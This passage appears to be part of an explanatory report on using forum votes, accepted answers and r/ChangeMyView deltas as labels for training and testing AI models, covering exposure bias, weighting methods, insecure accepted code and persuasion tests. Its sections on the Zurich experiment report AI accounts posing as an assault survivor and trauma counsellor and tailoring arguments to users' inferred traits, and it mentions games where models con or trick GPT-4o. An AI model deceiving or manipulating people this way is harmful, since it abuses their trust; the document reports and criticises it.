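If A was posted after B, the rule keeps the pair and labels A as better. This is still a mistake, because a late comment can reach more readers than an early one. B may have appeared when few people were reading and sunk down the page, while A arrived just before the discussion became popular and got an upvote that put it on top. The rule corrects for the time each comment had to collect votes, which is only one part of exposure.

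The rule does not correct for herding. Suppose an early comment has a score of 10 and a later one would normally finish with 9. If a quick upvote raises the later comment's final score by 25%, as in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, it finishes with about 11. The rule then treats the higher score as especially strong evidence that the comment is better, because it was posted later. Stanford's documentation says that the labels may differ from what people would choose if they voted independently, and thanks Stoddard for pointing this out.

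The rule also relies on early comments having an advantage. In forums like r/AskReddit, where later comments tend to score higher, it keeps wins by later comments, which are expected, and discards the more surprising wins by earlier ones.

### Texts that never enter the data

Many posts get too little attention for their votes to show how good they are. During Stoddard's two weeks of data collection, users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking. Stoddard also cites Gilbert's study of Reddit, in which over half of the popular images had been submitted before and ignored. The same image could get no upvotes the first time and thousands the second or third.

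Glenski and Weninger found that most Reddit comments never receive any votes. Stanford's minimum score of 2 excludes these, along with every comment that got at least as many downvotes as upvotes, so voters liked even the losing comment in each pair on balance. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to choose between fairly well-received comments, without any examples of comments the forum rejected. Developers may then use it to score outputs that are worse than anything in its training data.

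Sampling from popular posts, as Stanford's team did, narrows the data further. In a crowded discussion, far more people probably also see the first comment than the hundredth.

Deletion and moderation remove texts in ways related to their quality. An author may delete a comment after a few downvotes, which makes the surviving comments look better received than the full set was. A moderator may remove a comment before many people have seen it, so a low score reflects the moderator's speed more than readers' opinions. Dev and colleagues chose Stack Exchange over Reddit partly because earlier work had found gaps in the public Reddit archive. It is hard to tell how much missing comments change the labels, because nobody knows what votes they would have received.

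A question with fewer than two answers produces no pair to compare. Some methods need many more answers; Ye and colleagues, for example, left out posts with fewer than ten direct comments. These limits probably favour questions that many people feel able to answer over difficult ones that only a specialist would attempt.

### Inverse propensity weighting

If researchers know how likely people were to see each text, they can divide each vote by that probability, called the propensity. This method, inverse propensity weighting, gives more weight to votes on texts that few people saw.

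Suppose 2,000 people opened the thread with answers A and B. Half of them saw A, so its propensity is 0.5, and 15% saw B, so its propensity is 0.15. The weighted scores are

A: 50 / 0.5 = 100
B: 30 / 0.15 = 200.

These are estimates of what the answers would have scored if all 2,000 people had seen both, and they put B ahead.

The result depends on accurate propensities. If a researcher wrongly thought that 30% of visitors saw B, its weighted score would be 100 and the answers would tie. Weighting also can't correct the score of an answer that nobody saw, and it gives unstable estimates for answers that few people saw. If only 20 of the 2,000 visitors saw a third answer, each vote on it counts 100 times, and a single upvote puts it level with A. Researchers often cap the weights to prevent this, but capping leaves some of the bias in place.

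The calculation also assumes that the people who saw B would vote like those who didn't, but readers who scroll to the bottom of a page may be more patient than the rest, or unhappy with the answers at the top. Weighting doesn't correct for herding either, because it treats each vote as an honest reaction to the text.

### Counterfactual Voting Adjustment

Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, note that the exposure data used in earlier work of this kind are hard to obtain. Their method, CVA, uses the order in which people voted instead. For each vote, it reconstructs what the voter would have seen and models the chance that the vote is positive as

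P(upvote) = σ(q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D)).

Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of its earlier votes that were positive, L is its relative length, and D is its position, with 1 at the top. Fitting the model to the votes gives q for each answer and shows how strongly a community responds to position (β) and earlier votes (λ). The method then estimates how people would have voted on each answer across a typical mix of positions and vote histories.

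In a small demonstration, two answers each received three upvotes, one always in first place and the other always in second. CVA rated the second-place answer slightly higher in quality, 0.486 against 0.466, because its position explained less of its success. In another demonstration, CVA rated an answer with three upvotes followed by three downvotes lower than one whose votes had alternated. The model gives less weight to votes that follow the majority and more to votes that go against it.

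Liu and colleagues applied CVA to the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities, using questions with at least five answers. They dropped votes cast on an answer after it was accepted, partly because the site had kept accepted answers at the top. Since nobody knows the answers' true quality, they used two stand-ins for it, the sentiment of the comments under each answer and a helpfulness rating from GPT-4o. They compared CVA with raw scores and with an earlier model that corrects for herding but not for position. CVA agreed best with the stand-ins in 89 to 94 of the 120 communities, depending on the stand-in and the measure of agreement.

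Even so, the agreement was weak. In the politics community, the rank correlation with GPT-4o's ratings was 0.08 for raw scores and 0.26 for CVA. Ignoring ties, this means CVA put about 63% of answer pairs in the same order as GPT-4o, compared with 54% for raw scores. That was CVA's best result against GPT-4o's ratings among the eight communities the paper reports in detail. The paper also says that CVA had the highest correlation with comment sentiment in all eight, but its own figures show raw scores ahead in one, by 0.17 to 0.11.

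The two stand-ins are not independent. GPT-4o scored the sentiment of the comments and rated the answer's helpfulness in response to the same prompt, which included an instruction to take the comments into account. The commenters could also see the answer's score and position, so the comments may contain the same biases that CVA is meant to remove from the votes. Liu and colleagues leave the gap between GPT-4o's ratings and human evaluation for future work. CVA also did well on artificial votes with known qualities, but they had generated those votes with CVA's own formula.

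CVA requires that nothing other than length affects both an answer's standing on the page and the next vote. The badge results from Dev and colleagues make this doubtful, since an author's reputation may both raise an answer's standing and attract upvotes. The method also leaves out people who read an answer and didn't vote. If A's 50 points and B's 30 had come entirely from upvotes, every recorded vote on both answers would be positive, and CVA couldn't show that 5% of A's readers had upvoted it and 10% of B's had.

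Researchers also need the sequence of votes, which Stack Exchange publishes. The Stanford dataset records only a final score for each Reddit comment, so nobody could apply CVA to it without collecting more data.

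## Are upvoted and accepted answers the correct ones?

An answer on Stack Overflow can satisfy the asker, or get the most votes, without being correct. In the Python thread, the asker accepted a correct answer, but the answer with the most votes was wrong.

Researchers sometimes equate acceptance with quality. Omondiagbe, Licorish and MacDonell (2019), in *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers*, assumed that the accepted answer is the best in its thread, partly because they thought users could manipulate votes. Yang, Hussain and Lopes (2016), in *From Query to Usable Code*, also chose acceptance over votes, reasoning that the asker can best judge whether an answer solves the problem. They conceded that askers make mistakes and that the top-voted answer may be more usable.

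The asker usually knows the problem best but knows less about the solution. A programmer with a connection error can see that a fix removes the error without understanding what else it does. Once something works, the asker has little reason to wait or come back for a better answer. Voters may collectively know more, but many have no need to run the code.

Askers may also rely on rough signs of quality, such as length. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* examined a large sample of threads, in which the accepted answer was the longest 63% of the time. The threads averaged about 2.2 answers, so chance would give a little under 50%. Longer answers may be better, so this doesn't show that the askers chose badly.

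### Accepted answers and independent readers

The 66% agreement between askers and independent evaluators mentioned earlier comes from the same study. Guessing would give 50%. The figure is based on 184 questions with two answers each, all with the accepted answer posted second, so the asker could have seen both. The researchers were testing whether gender affects acceptance, so each pair had one answer from a user with an apparently male name and one from a user with an apparently female name. They found no systematic bias.

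Ten crowd-workers with jobs in information technology judged each question without seeing usernames or scores. No question or answer could exceed 1,000 characters. Each worker picked an answer and rated their confidence, and the answer with the higher total confidence won. With 184 questions, the margin of error puts the result between about 59% and 73%.

The evaluators often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This matters because errors by the evaluators lower the agreement rate just as errors by the askers do. If both groups picked the better answer 78% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on

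0.78² + 0.22² ≈ 0.66

of the questions. So the result doesn't mean that askers chose the worse answer a third of the time.

Screening workers may have raised the figure a little. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, and the checks were questions on which Stack Overflow and all their language models agreed. A worker therefore had to choose an accepted answer to stay in the study.

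### Code that works but isn't safe

Insecure code often works, so askers and voters can't find the flaw just by running it. For *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Fischer, Wang and colleagues labelled 1,429 Stack Overflow answers containing Java security code. They counted an answer as insecure if it had any of a list of known weaknesses, such as a broken encryption method. They found 644 insecure answers (45%). Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 were insecure (also 45%), so acceptance was no guide to security in this sample.

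The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. Fischer and colleagues take this as a sign that insecure answers attract more attention. But comparing the scores by rank, which limits the effect of a few huge ones, showed no difference (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably explain the gap between the averages. So there is good evidence that votes don't identify secure code, but only weak evidence that voters prefer insecure code.

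Encrypted connections were the worst category, with 355 insecure answers out of 505. A program normally refuses to connect if it can't verify a server's certificate, and the easiest way to get rid of the error is to stop checking certificates. The program will then also connect to an impostor. In one group of 32 answers with similar code that skipped the check, askers accepted 13, and only one answer warned against using the code in a real product. Some other insecure answers recommended methods whose weaknesses became known only later.

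The 45% figure comes from Fischer and colleagues' sample of security code that appeared in at least two places on Stack Overflow, so it doesn't describe the site as a whole. The answers in the sample also tended to have more views than the rest. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024) summarises a study in which Rahman and colleagues searched 529,054 blocks of Python code for six insecure practices and found them in 3,685, or 0.7%. Most of the blocks searched probably had nothing to do with security.

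Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018), in *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, looked for a broader kind of fault, the misuse of ready-made Java functions, such as opening a file and never closing it. They learned 180 patterns of correct use from 380,000 GitHub projects and confirmed them against online documentation. They then checked 217,818 Stack Overflow posts and found at least one violation in about 31% of them. The rate was 29% among posts that were accepted or endorsed by other programmers and 34% among the rest, so approval was only a very weak sign of better code.

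These are rates of potential misuse. Two of the researchers inspected 400 of the flagged posts and judged that 289 could harm a program if someone reused the code unchanged. If that share holds for all flagged posts, about 22% of all posts studied had a harmful fault that the method could detect. An answer that leaves out error handling to keep an example short may still be a good explanation, even if its code shouldn't be copied as is.

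Such figures may not hold for today's Stack Overflow. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six studies of code on the site with newer data, and four gave significantly different results. In one case, the share of C and C++ snippets with vulnerabilities had risen. The two studies whose results held up were about the misuse of cryptography in Java. Jallow and Bugiel suggest they held up because only specialists can find and fix such faults, which would also explain why ordinary votes don't expose them. They did not repeat the comparisons with votes and acceptance by Fischer and Zhang and their colleagues.

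### Experts and upvotes

Answers about biology or law can't be tested by running them, as code can, so the best available standard is usually a specialist's opinion. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to compare long answers from Reddit. The history questions came from r/AskHistorians and the others from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations. Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in the field, and they reported spending 15 to 30 minutes per question. For 65 questions, the experts chose between a highly upvoted answer and one with fewer upvotes.

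The experts preferred the answer with more upvotes 62.4% of the time, averaged across the seven fields. This ranged from 40% in technology to 80% in history, but the samples were too small for the individual results to mean much. Technology had ten pairs and one expert, and history had five pairs. Even the average could easily be ten points too high or too low. Xu and colleagues intended this comparison only as a sanity check and describe upvotes as a noisy proxy for quality.

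For comparison with the 62.4%, two experts in the same study who judged the same pair agreed about 80% of the time, so even an excellent signal would fall well short of 100%. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the experts on 68% of a larger set of pairs, which included machine-written answers. In that set, the experts preferred answers by GPT-3, an early large language model, to highly upvoted human answers 61.8% of the time. A model trained to imitate highly upvoted Reddit answers would therefore have learned from answers that experts often ranked below GPT-3's.

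Experts and laypeople seem to look for different things in an answer. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of their experts' explanations with 50 by crowd-workers from an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd-workers 20 times. The crowd-workers cared more about conciseness and specific detail. The two groups had judged different questions, which may account for part of the difference. But *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reports a similar problem with answers from r/explainlikeimfive. Its annotators, mostly graduate students in computer science, often didn't know the topics and found it hard to tell whether an answer was correct. Many of the forum's voters probably have the same difficulty.

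### When votes may track correctness better

Programming has an advantage over most subjects because the asker can often try an answer within minutes. If the code crashes or gives the wrong output, the asker is unlikely to accept the answer, and later readers who try it can vote it down.

The best support for this comes from Yang and colleagues, who extracted code from accepted answers and ran it. Only 26% of 527,774 Python snippets ran unchanged, but many of the rest were fragments that depended on code the asker already had. In a random sample of 50 snippets that did run, 64% were single words and only 16% fully answered the question.

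The results were better for runnable snippets with several lines. Of 50 such snippets, 33 answered the question fully, and another 12 were correct but incomplete, for example because they repaired only the faulty lines of a longer program. But the sample left out code that didn't run. The researchers also didn't test unaccepted answers, so the study doesn't show how much of the success was due to the asker's judgement.

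The security results fit the same explanation. Askers can see whether a program connects but can't easily see whether the connection is safe, so acceptance may be decent evidence that an answer works but useless as evidence that it is secure.

Strict moderation might also help, because it removes bad answers before voters can reward them. Moderators on r/AskHistorians expect detailed answers and require writers to provide sources on request. Historians preferred the higher-voted answer there in 80% of their judgements, the best result in any field. But that figure comes from five pairs of answers, and the figure for biology was 77% on r/explainlikeimfive, which has no such rule. Testing the idea would require many more questions from forums with different rules.

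### Grading by similarity to the accepted answer

A benchmark can also score a model by how similar its answer is to the accepted one. This adds another source of error, because two correct answers can look very different.

Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024), in *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, put 768 Stack Overflow questions to ChatGPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, and compared the replies with the accepted answers. They used a program that turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. The similarity of texts a and b is then

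cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. ChatGPT averaged 0.64 and LLaMA-2 averaged 0.62. Da Silva and colleagues treat this as a measure of reliability, but three of their examples show why it is a poor one.

| Question | Model | Is the reply correct? | Similarity to accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the keys with empty values in a Java map | ChatGPT | Yes | 0.92 |
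| Find the keys with empty values in a Java map | LLaMA-2 | No | 0.72 |
| Export a PDF with a fillable text box from Power BI | ChatGPT | Yes | 0.10 |

The last question asked for something that Power BI, a data-reporting program, couldn't do. The accepted answer explained that it was impossible. ChatGPT agreed but also suggested alternatives, which made its reply look very different from the accepted one.

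In the Java question, the asker had a map, a table that paired five colours (the keys) with their codes (the values). Two codes were missing, and the asker wanted the names of those two colours. LLaMA-2's program was nearly the same as the accepted one, but it searched the values instead of the keys, so it would return two blanks. Its similarity was still above LLaMA-2's average. Any pass mark low enough to let the correct Power BI reply through would also pass this wrong one.

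Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that correct replies can score low, but still consider the measure good at recognising similar answers. That may be so, but the Java example shows that a similar answer can be wrong. The researchers also asked the two models to rate how similar the answers were in meaning. The models' ratings agreed no better than chance, and ChatGPT gave inconsistent ratings when asked again.

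Similarity measures do little better on long explanations. Xu and colleagues tested three that compare an answer with a human-written reference, and these matched the experts' preferences 57% to 62% of the time. Picking the longer answer matched those preferences 68% of the time.

Grading by similarity is even less suitable when the accepted answer is wrong. Fischer and colleagues describe a question about encrypting text in Java for which the asker accepted an answer recommending DES, an insecure method. A secure answer appeared two years later. A benchmark that used the accepted answer as its reference could score a model higher for recommending DES than for recommending a secure method.

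### Testing the answer itself

Researchers can instead label code answers by running the code and checking what it does. A test for the Python question could supply the list [3, 1, 3, 2] and require [3, 1, 2] back. The set answer would normally return [1, 2, 3] and fail, whatever its score, while the correct answers would pass even though they look nothing alike. The researcher doesn't need to know which answer the asker accepted.

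A test covers only what its designer thought to check. If the list were [1, 1, 2, 3], the set answer would normally pass too, because Python tends to return small whole numbers in ascending order. Similarly, code that accepts every certificate passes a test of whether a program can connect. To catch it, the designer would have to add a server with a false certificate and check that the program refuses to connect. Tests move the judgement from the asker to the designer, but they at least make the standard explicit, so other people can inspect and improve it.

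Many answers on Stack Exchange can't be checked by running them, and some questions have no known answer to compare against. *UQ* (2025) presents a benchmark of these unsolved questions. Models propose answers, and automated checks called validators filter out those with detected problems. Passing the validators doesn't prove an answer correct, but the filtering leaves human reviewers with fewer answers to examine.

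This avoids mistaken accepted answers but makes the benchmark depend on the validators and reviewers. The researchers say the validators are often wrong. They also chose methods that work across many subjects, although a specialised tool, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, could be more powerful in its own field.

The unsolved questions have no answer key, so the researchers compared validators on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of similarly difficult and varied questions with known answers. A validator that does well on the exam may still do worse on the unsolved questions, where it could face errors that no specialist has yet learned to recognise.

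## Does a delta show that a mind was changed, and what have AI tests built on it measured?

We can only find out whether an argument changed someone's view by asking them or watching what they do afterwards. Members of r/ChangeMyView report that a comment changed their view by awarding it a delta. A delta is good evidence that the comment had some effect on the person who awarded it, but weaker evidence of how large the effect was, how long it lasted or whether the comment would persuade anyone else.

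Kal Turnbull founded the forum in 2013, at age 17. WLRN (2017) reported that people who post a view must explain their reasoning and be willing to reply within three hours. Direct replies must challenge at least one aspect of the view or ask a clarifying question. Nobody can award a delta to the person who posted the view. A program called DeltaBot confirms each award and keeps a public leaderboard.

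In the comments under Caplan's blog post *change my view* (2015), Peter Hurley, then a moderator, described some problems with the data. DeltaBot rejected any award without an explanation of about 200 characters. It had also been broken for several weeks, during which another moderator tracked deltas with a separate program. Moderators removed many comments at their own discretion, and on an average day took down two or three posts by people who had no intention of changing their minds.

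### The standard corpus

Many studies of deltas use a collection that Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) built for *Winning Arguments*. It covers January 2013 to August 2015 and contains 20,626 discussions with about 1.26 million posts and comments. Researchers still use it. *ARGUS* (2026), for example, draws on it to study storytelling in arguments and treats the delta as an explicit signal of success.

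Any user can award a delta, but Tan and colleagues count only those from the person who posted the view. Their corpus therefore treats a comment that persuades other readers but not the poster as a failure.

About 70% of posts with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster ended without a delta. Posters who awarded any gave 1.5 on average. Since a typical discussion has 54 replies, only about one comment in a hundred earns a delta from the poster. The share of posts with a delta depends on the sample, though. Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues found at least one delta on 47% of about 40,000 political and social posts from a longer period (*On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*).

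To study what makes an argument persuasive, Tan and colleagues paired each winning argument with a losing one from the same discussion, choosing the one whose opening reply had the most similar vocabulary. Both arguments in a pair therefore addressed the same poster and the same original view. They also required at least three losing arguments before the poster's last reply, to make it more likely that the poster had seen the alternatives. On these pairs, picking the longer opening reply identified the winner about 60% of the time. A model that compared each reply's wording with the original post reached about 65%. Winning replies tended to use words that the poster hadn't.

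Deltas also depend on timing, as votes do. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. The advantage also held for people commenting on the forum for the first time, so experienced debaters arriving early doesn't fully explain it. A late argument may be as good as an early one but repeat a point that has already earned someone else a delta.

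### Reversal, modification and concession

A delta can mark a complete reversal, a modified view or a small concession. *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract by researchers at the University of Zurich, includes an edited thread in which someone argues for higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. That person would reverse their view by deciding that all teachers should earn the same, or modify it by supporting higher pay only during a severe shortage. They would make a small concession if they accepted that unequal pay causes resentment but still thought it worthwhile.

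The poster in that thread awarded two deltas. With one, the poster thanked a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored, which sounds like a concession. The other went to someone who suggested raising every teacher's pay. The poster agreed that all teachers should earn enough to prevent a shortage, which is at least a modification of the poster's view. The Next Web described another discussion in which a poster wanted hospitals to forcibly admit overweight people and awarded a delta for an argument that addressed "a small part" of their thinking.

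A simple count of deltas doesn't show how far each poster's view moved. Suppose three posters each start at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is complete agreement with the view they posted. After reading the replies, they end at 30, 65 and 78. If each awards a delta, all three count as equal successes. A fourth poster who moves from 80 to 60 but doesn't award a delta is counted the same as someone who didn't move at all. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, acknowledge that the labels combine partial concessions with complete shifts. Researchers could recover some of the difference by reading the explanations that accompany deltas.

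### Who awards deltas, and whether the change lasts

The forum invites people who "accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view". They choose which view to post, and some probably choose one they already doubt. Moderators then remove posts by people who seem unwilling to reconsider. A voter who sees a political advert has not agreed to reconsider anything, and Tan and colleagues warn that persuasion may work differently where people are less open-minded.

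Hurley pointed out that many posters were not regulars, so the people being persuaded may be more varied than those persuading them. Caplan, an economist, still considered sample bias the obvious problem.

Posters also award deltas in public, to people who have spent time on their question. Some may award one out of politeness or to end a tiring argument, while others may hide a change of mind to save face. In Hurley's experience, outright fakery was uncommon and fairly easy to spot, because sincere posters don't usually give in to the first reply.

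Even a sincere delta shows only what someone thought shortly after reading an argument. One of Caplan's readers changed their mind on moderately important topics and later changed it back, a reversal the forum could not record.

Some evidence links deltas to later changes in behaviour. Petruzzellis and colleagues compared where people commented on Reddit in the year before and the year after their post. For a handful of the 51 political and social forums examined, people who had awarded a delta were more likely to start or stop taking part. For instance, they were roughly 20% more likely to leave r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. But people whose politics were already shifting may be more likely to award a delta, so the argument that earned it may not have caused them to join or leave a forum.

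### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI (2024) published a system card, a report on safety tests, for its o1 model in December. For one test, OpenAI had several models write replies to posts from r/ChangeMyView. Hired raters, not the original posters, saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these evaluations. The raters didn't need to hold the poster's view, so the test measured how persuasive a reply looked to a third party, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

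OpenAI placed o1, GPT-4o and two other models at about the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. It defined the percentile as the chance that a random AI reply gets a higher rating than a random human reply, whereas readers would normally take it to mean the share of human writers whose replies were worse than the model's. Errors in the ratings pull this chance towards 50%, so it can differ considerably from a writer's true rank.

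To see how much, suppose that the quality of human replies follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each rating equals the reply's quality plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 1. A writer whose replies are always at the true 95th percentile has a quality of 1.645. The average gap between this writer's ratings and those of random human replies is then 1.645. The variance of the gap is 3, because the human replies vary by 1 and each of the two ratings adds an error variance of 1. The chance that the writer gets the higher rating is

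P = Φ(1.645 / √3) ≈ Φ(0.95) ≈ 0.83,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. By OpenAI's definition, this writer would be at only the 83rd percentile. The same assumptions give these conversions:

| Chance of out-rating a random human reply | True percentile |
|---|---|
| 80% | 93rd |
| 83% | 95th |
| 90% | 99th |
| 95% | 99.8th |

OpenAI considered anything above its 95th percentile clearly superhuman. On these assumptions, a writer would have to be better than 99.8% of people to reach that threshold, and the models in the card would rank between the 93rd and 99th percentiles of people. OpenAI gave no estimate of rater error, so the true conversion between its percentiles and a writer's rank among people is unknown. If the raters made no errors, the two would be the same for a writer of constant quality. If their errors were twice as large as assumed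 here, a writer better than 95% of people would beat a random human reply only about 71% of the time.

It is also unclear which human replies OpenAI used. OpenAI describes collecting "existing persuasive human responses" but defines the percentile using a randomly selected human response. Beating the human replies 80–90% of the time would be impressive if they had earned deltas, but much less so if they were ordinary comments, some of them hurried or off the point. OpenAI concluded that o1 was about as persuasive as human writers and did not outperform the best of them.

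OpenAI repeated the test for its o3-mini model and reported the same range. The system card for GPT-4.5 did not include the test. In that card, OpenAI said it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because real-world risk also depends on how people personalise content, distribute it at scale and present it over time.

That left two automated games, which OpenAI had already been using alongside the ChangeMyView test. In one, the model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o; GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of conversations. In the other, the model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without GPT-4o guessing what the game is; GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time. These games are easy to repeat, but they involve no human participants, so they can't measure whether a model changes a person's mind.

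### The Zurich field experiment

The University of Zurich researchers tested AI arguments on the posters themselves, without telling them. From November 2024 to March 2025, semi-automated accounts commented on 1,061 new r/ChangeMyView posts. The researchers had first excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. They then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

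- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
- In the community-aligned condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

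For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and a judge model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content. The winning draft usually appeared after about 15 minutes.

After discarding posts that someone had later deleted, the researchers had 478 left. *Can AI Change Your View?* gives these results:

| Source of comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Rank among active users |
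|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98th percentile |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99th percentile |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88th percentile |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% | – |

The AI comments earned deltas roughly three to six times as often as human comments. The active users in the last column had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. Even among those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year, the personalised condition ranked at the 98th percentile.

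### How fair was the comparison with people?

The experiment randomised posts among the AI conditions, so differences between those conditions are fairly easy to interpret. It did not randomise posts between AI and human commenters, because people chose where to comment. Many of them presumably posted the first thing they wrote, whereas the AI comment was the one the judge rated best of 16 drafts. The experiment therefore compared ordinary forum users with a complete AI system, and it can't show how much of the AI's lead came from better writing.

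The way the researchers averaged the human results may also have made the AI look more persuasive by comparison. They pooled all direct human replies, so posts with more replies counted more, but the AI commented once on each post. Suppose one post has 5 direct replies and another has 95, and each poster awards one delta. The pooled human success rate is 2 in 100, or 2%. A commenter as good as the average person in each discussion would succeed 20% of the time on the first post and about 1% on the second, for an average of about 10.5%. A commenter with only average skill would therefore appear about five times as persuasive as other people.

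Reply speed adds to this problem because early challengers do better, but the researchers say their results held when they controlled for the time between a post and its comments. Careless commenters are also unlikely to explain the whole gap, since even frequent and successful users rarely matched the AI. The scoring favoured the human side in one respect, because a human reply counted as successful if anyone awarded a delta anywhere in the conversation beneath it.

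Deletions are another concern, because the researchers discarded 583 of their 1,061 posts (55%). Posters who refuse to reconsider are likely to have their posts taken down, which would leave a more persuadable group. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the 478 remaining posts produced around 70 deltas. In the worst case, where none of the discarded posts produced any, the overall AI rate falls from 14.6% to 6.6%. That is still more than twice the human rate, although treating deleted posts differently in the human baseline would change that rate too.

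Press reports gave a different success rate, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. The two sets of figures are compatible because the abstract has one observation per post, while the accounts evidently wrote more than one comment in many discussions. About 67 of the 137 deltas must have come from discarded posts or from additional awards in the remaining discussions. If all 67 came from different discarded posts, the success rate on discarded posts was about 11%, not far below the rate on the posts the researchers kept. In that case, deletions explain little of the AI's lead.

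The lies are harder to correct for. According to the forum's moderators, some accounts claimed invented histories, including those of a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. A poster may have awarded a delta because of experience the commenter didn't have. Honest users can't choose a life story to suit the argument. Chen and colleagues found that appeals to credibility, which include personal experience, did poorly alone on r/ChangeMyView but made other kinds of argument more successful. The Zurich rates therefore measure how persuasive the models were when they could lie about who they were.

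### Why did the model trained on deltas do worst?

The community-aligned model was trained on comments that had earned deltas, but its own comments earned about half as many deltas as those of the generic models. With roughly 160 posts in each condition, the difference is about two standard errors, so it is probably real but could be much smaller than measured.

The fine-tuning may not be the cause. The community-aligned drafts all came from GPT-4o, while the other conditions mixed drafts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Using three models probably gave the judge more variety to choose from. Isolating the effect of fine-tuning would have required a condition that used only ordinary GPT-4o.

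This kind of training is also unlikely to help much. The model learned to imitate successful comments without seeing unsuccessful ones, so its training did not distinguish the features that persuaded posters from those common to all comments on the forum. Many of the successful comments may also have earned deltas because they arrived early or because the poster was unusually receptive. Imitating them could make a capable model write more like the average forum user, who seldom earns a delta.

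A larger set of experiments supports the same conclusion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The gain was only 0.26 percentage points on their attitude scale, which could easily be chance. They then had more success with a reward model that predicted how much each possible reply would change someone's belief. Using it to choose the best of at least 12 replies added 2.32 points to a baseline effect of 7.3. The reward model had learned from measured belief changes of every size, which contain more information than a collection of successes.

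### Objections to the experiment

The forum's moderators objected that its users had not agreed to take part in an experiment and that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. They also regarded the false identities as psychological manipulation of people who had come for an honest discussion. The personalised condition also raised a privacy problem, because the researchers had a model infer sensitive facts about users from their posting history and then used those facts to influence them.

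The researchers replied that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, that they had checked the comments for harm and that they had always planned to tell the community afterwards. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Asking for consent would have told posters that they might be arguing with a machine, which could have changed how they responded. In their abstract, the researchers report that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments, and they urge platforms to improve their detection of such campaigns.

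That explains why the researchers ran the study in secret, but not why they gave the accounts false biographies. They could have tested AI arguments on unsuspecting posters without the biographies, and the results would have been easier to interpret. After the criticism, they decided not to publish a full paper, so others can examine only a short account of the methods.

### Can models predict deltas?

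If a model could tell which comments earn deltas, researchers could test new arguments without involving the forum's users. Chen and colleagues tried this with eight models in an August 2026 study. They formed 3,016 pairs of direct replies to posts in the corpus by Tan and colleagues, each with one reply that had earned a delta and one that hadn't. The models played the original poster and decided, for each reply separately, whether it had changed the poster's view.

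The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The scores ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. Half of the replies had earned deltas, so chance agreement was 50%. The models were therefore right about 54% to 59% of the time.

Changing the models' role didn't fix this. When they predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers, all of them accepted fewer replies. In its original role, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite wrongly accepted a reply in 37.6% of its judgements and wrongly rejected a reply in 8.0%. As an observer, it wrongly accepted a reply in 8.6% and wrongly rejected a reply in 38.2%, so its total error rate barely changed, from 45.6% to 46.8%.

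Some of the disagreement probably comes from the labels. A reply counted as unsuccessful if it earned a delta only after further discussion, and the poster may never have read some of the other replies labelled unsuccessful. The study also has no human score on the same task, so it doesn't show how well anyone could do. On a similar task in a pilot study by Tan and colleagues, human judges did no better than chance at telling which of two posters would change their view.

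But noisy labels can't fully explain why the models disagreed with the posters, because the models agreed considerably more with one another. Posters were more likely to reward replies that introduced new content, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. A test that replaces posters with a model is therefore likely to reward arguments that models rate as persuasive. The same concern applies to the judge that picked the best of 16 drafts in Zurich, although posters still decided whether to award deltas there.

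### Experiments that measure attitudes before and after

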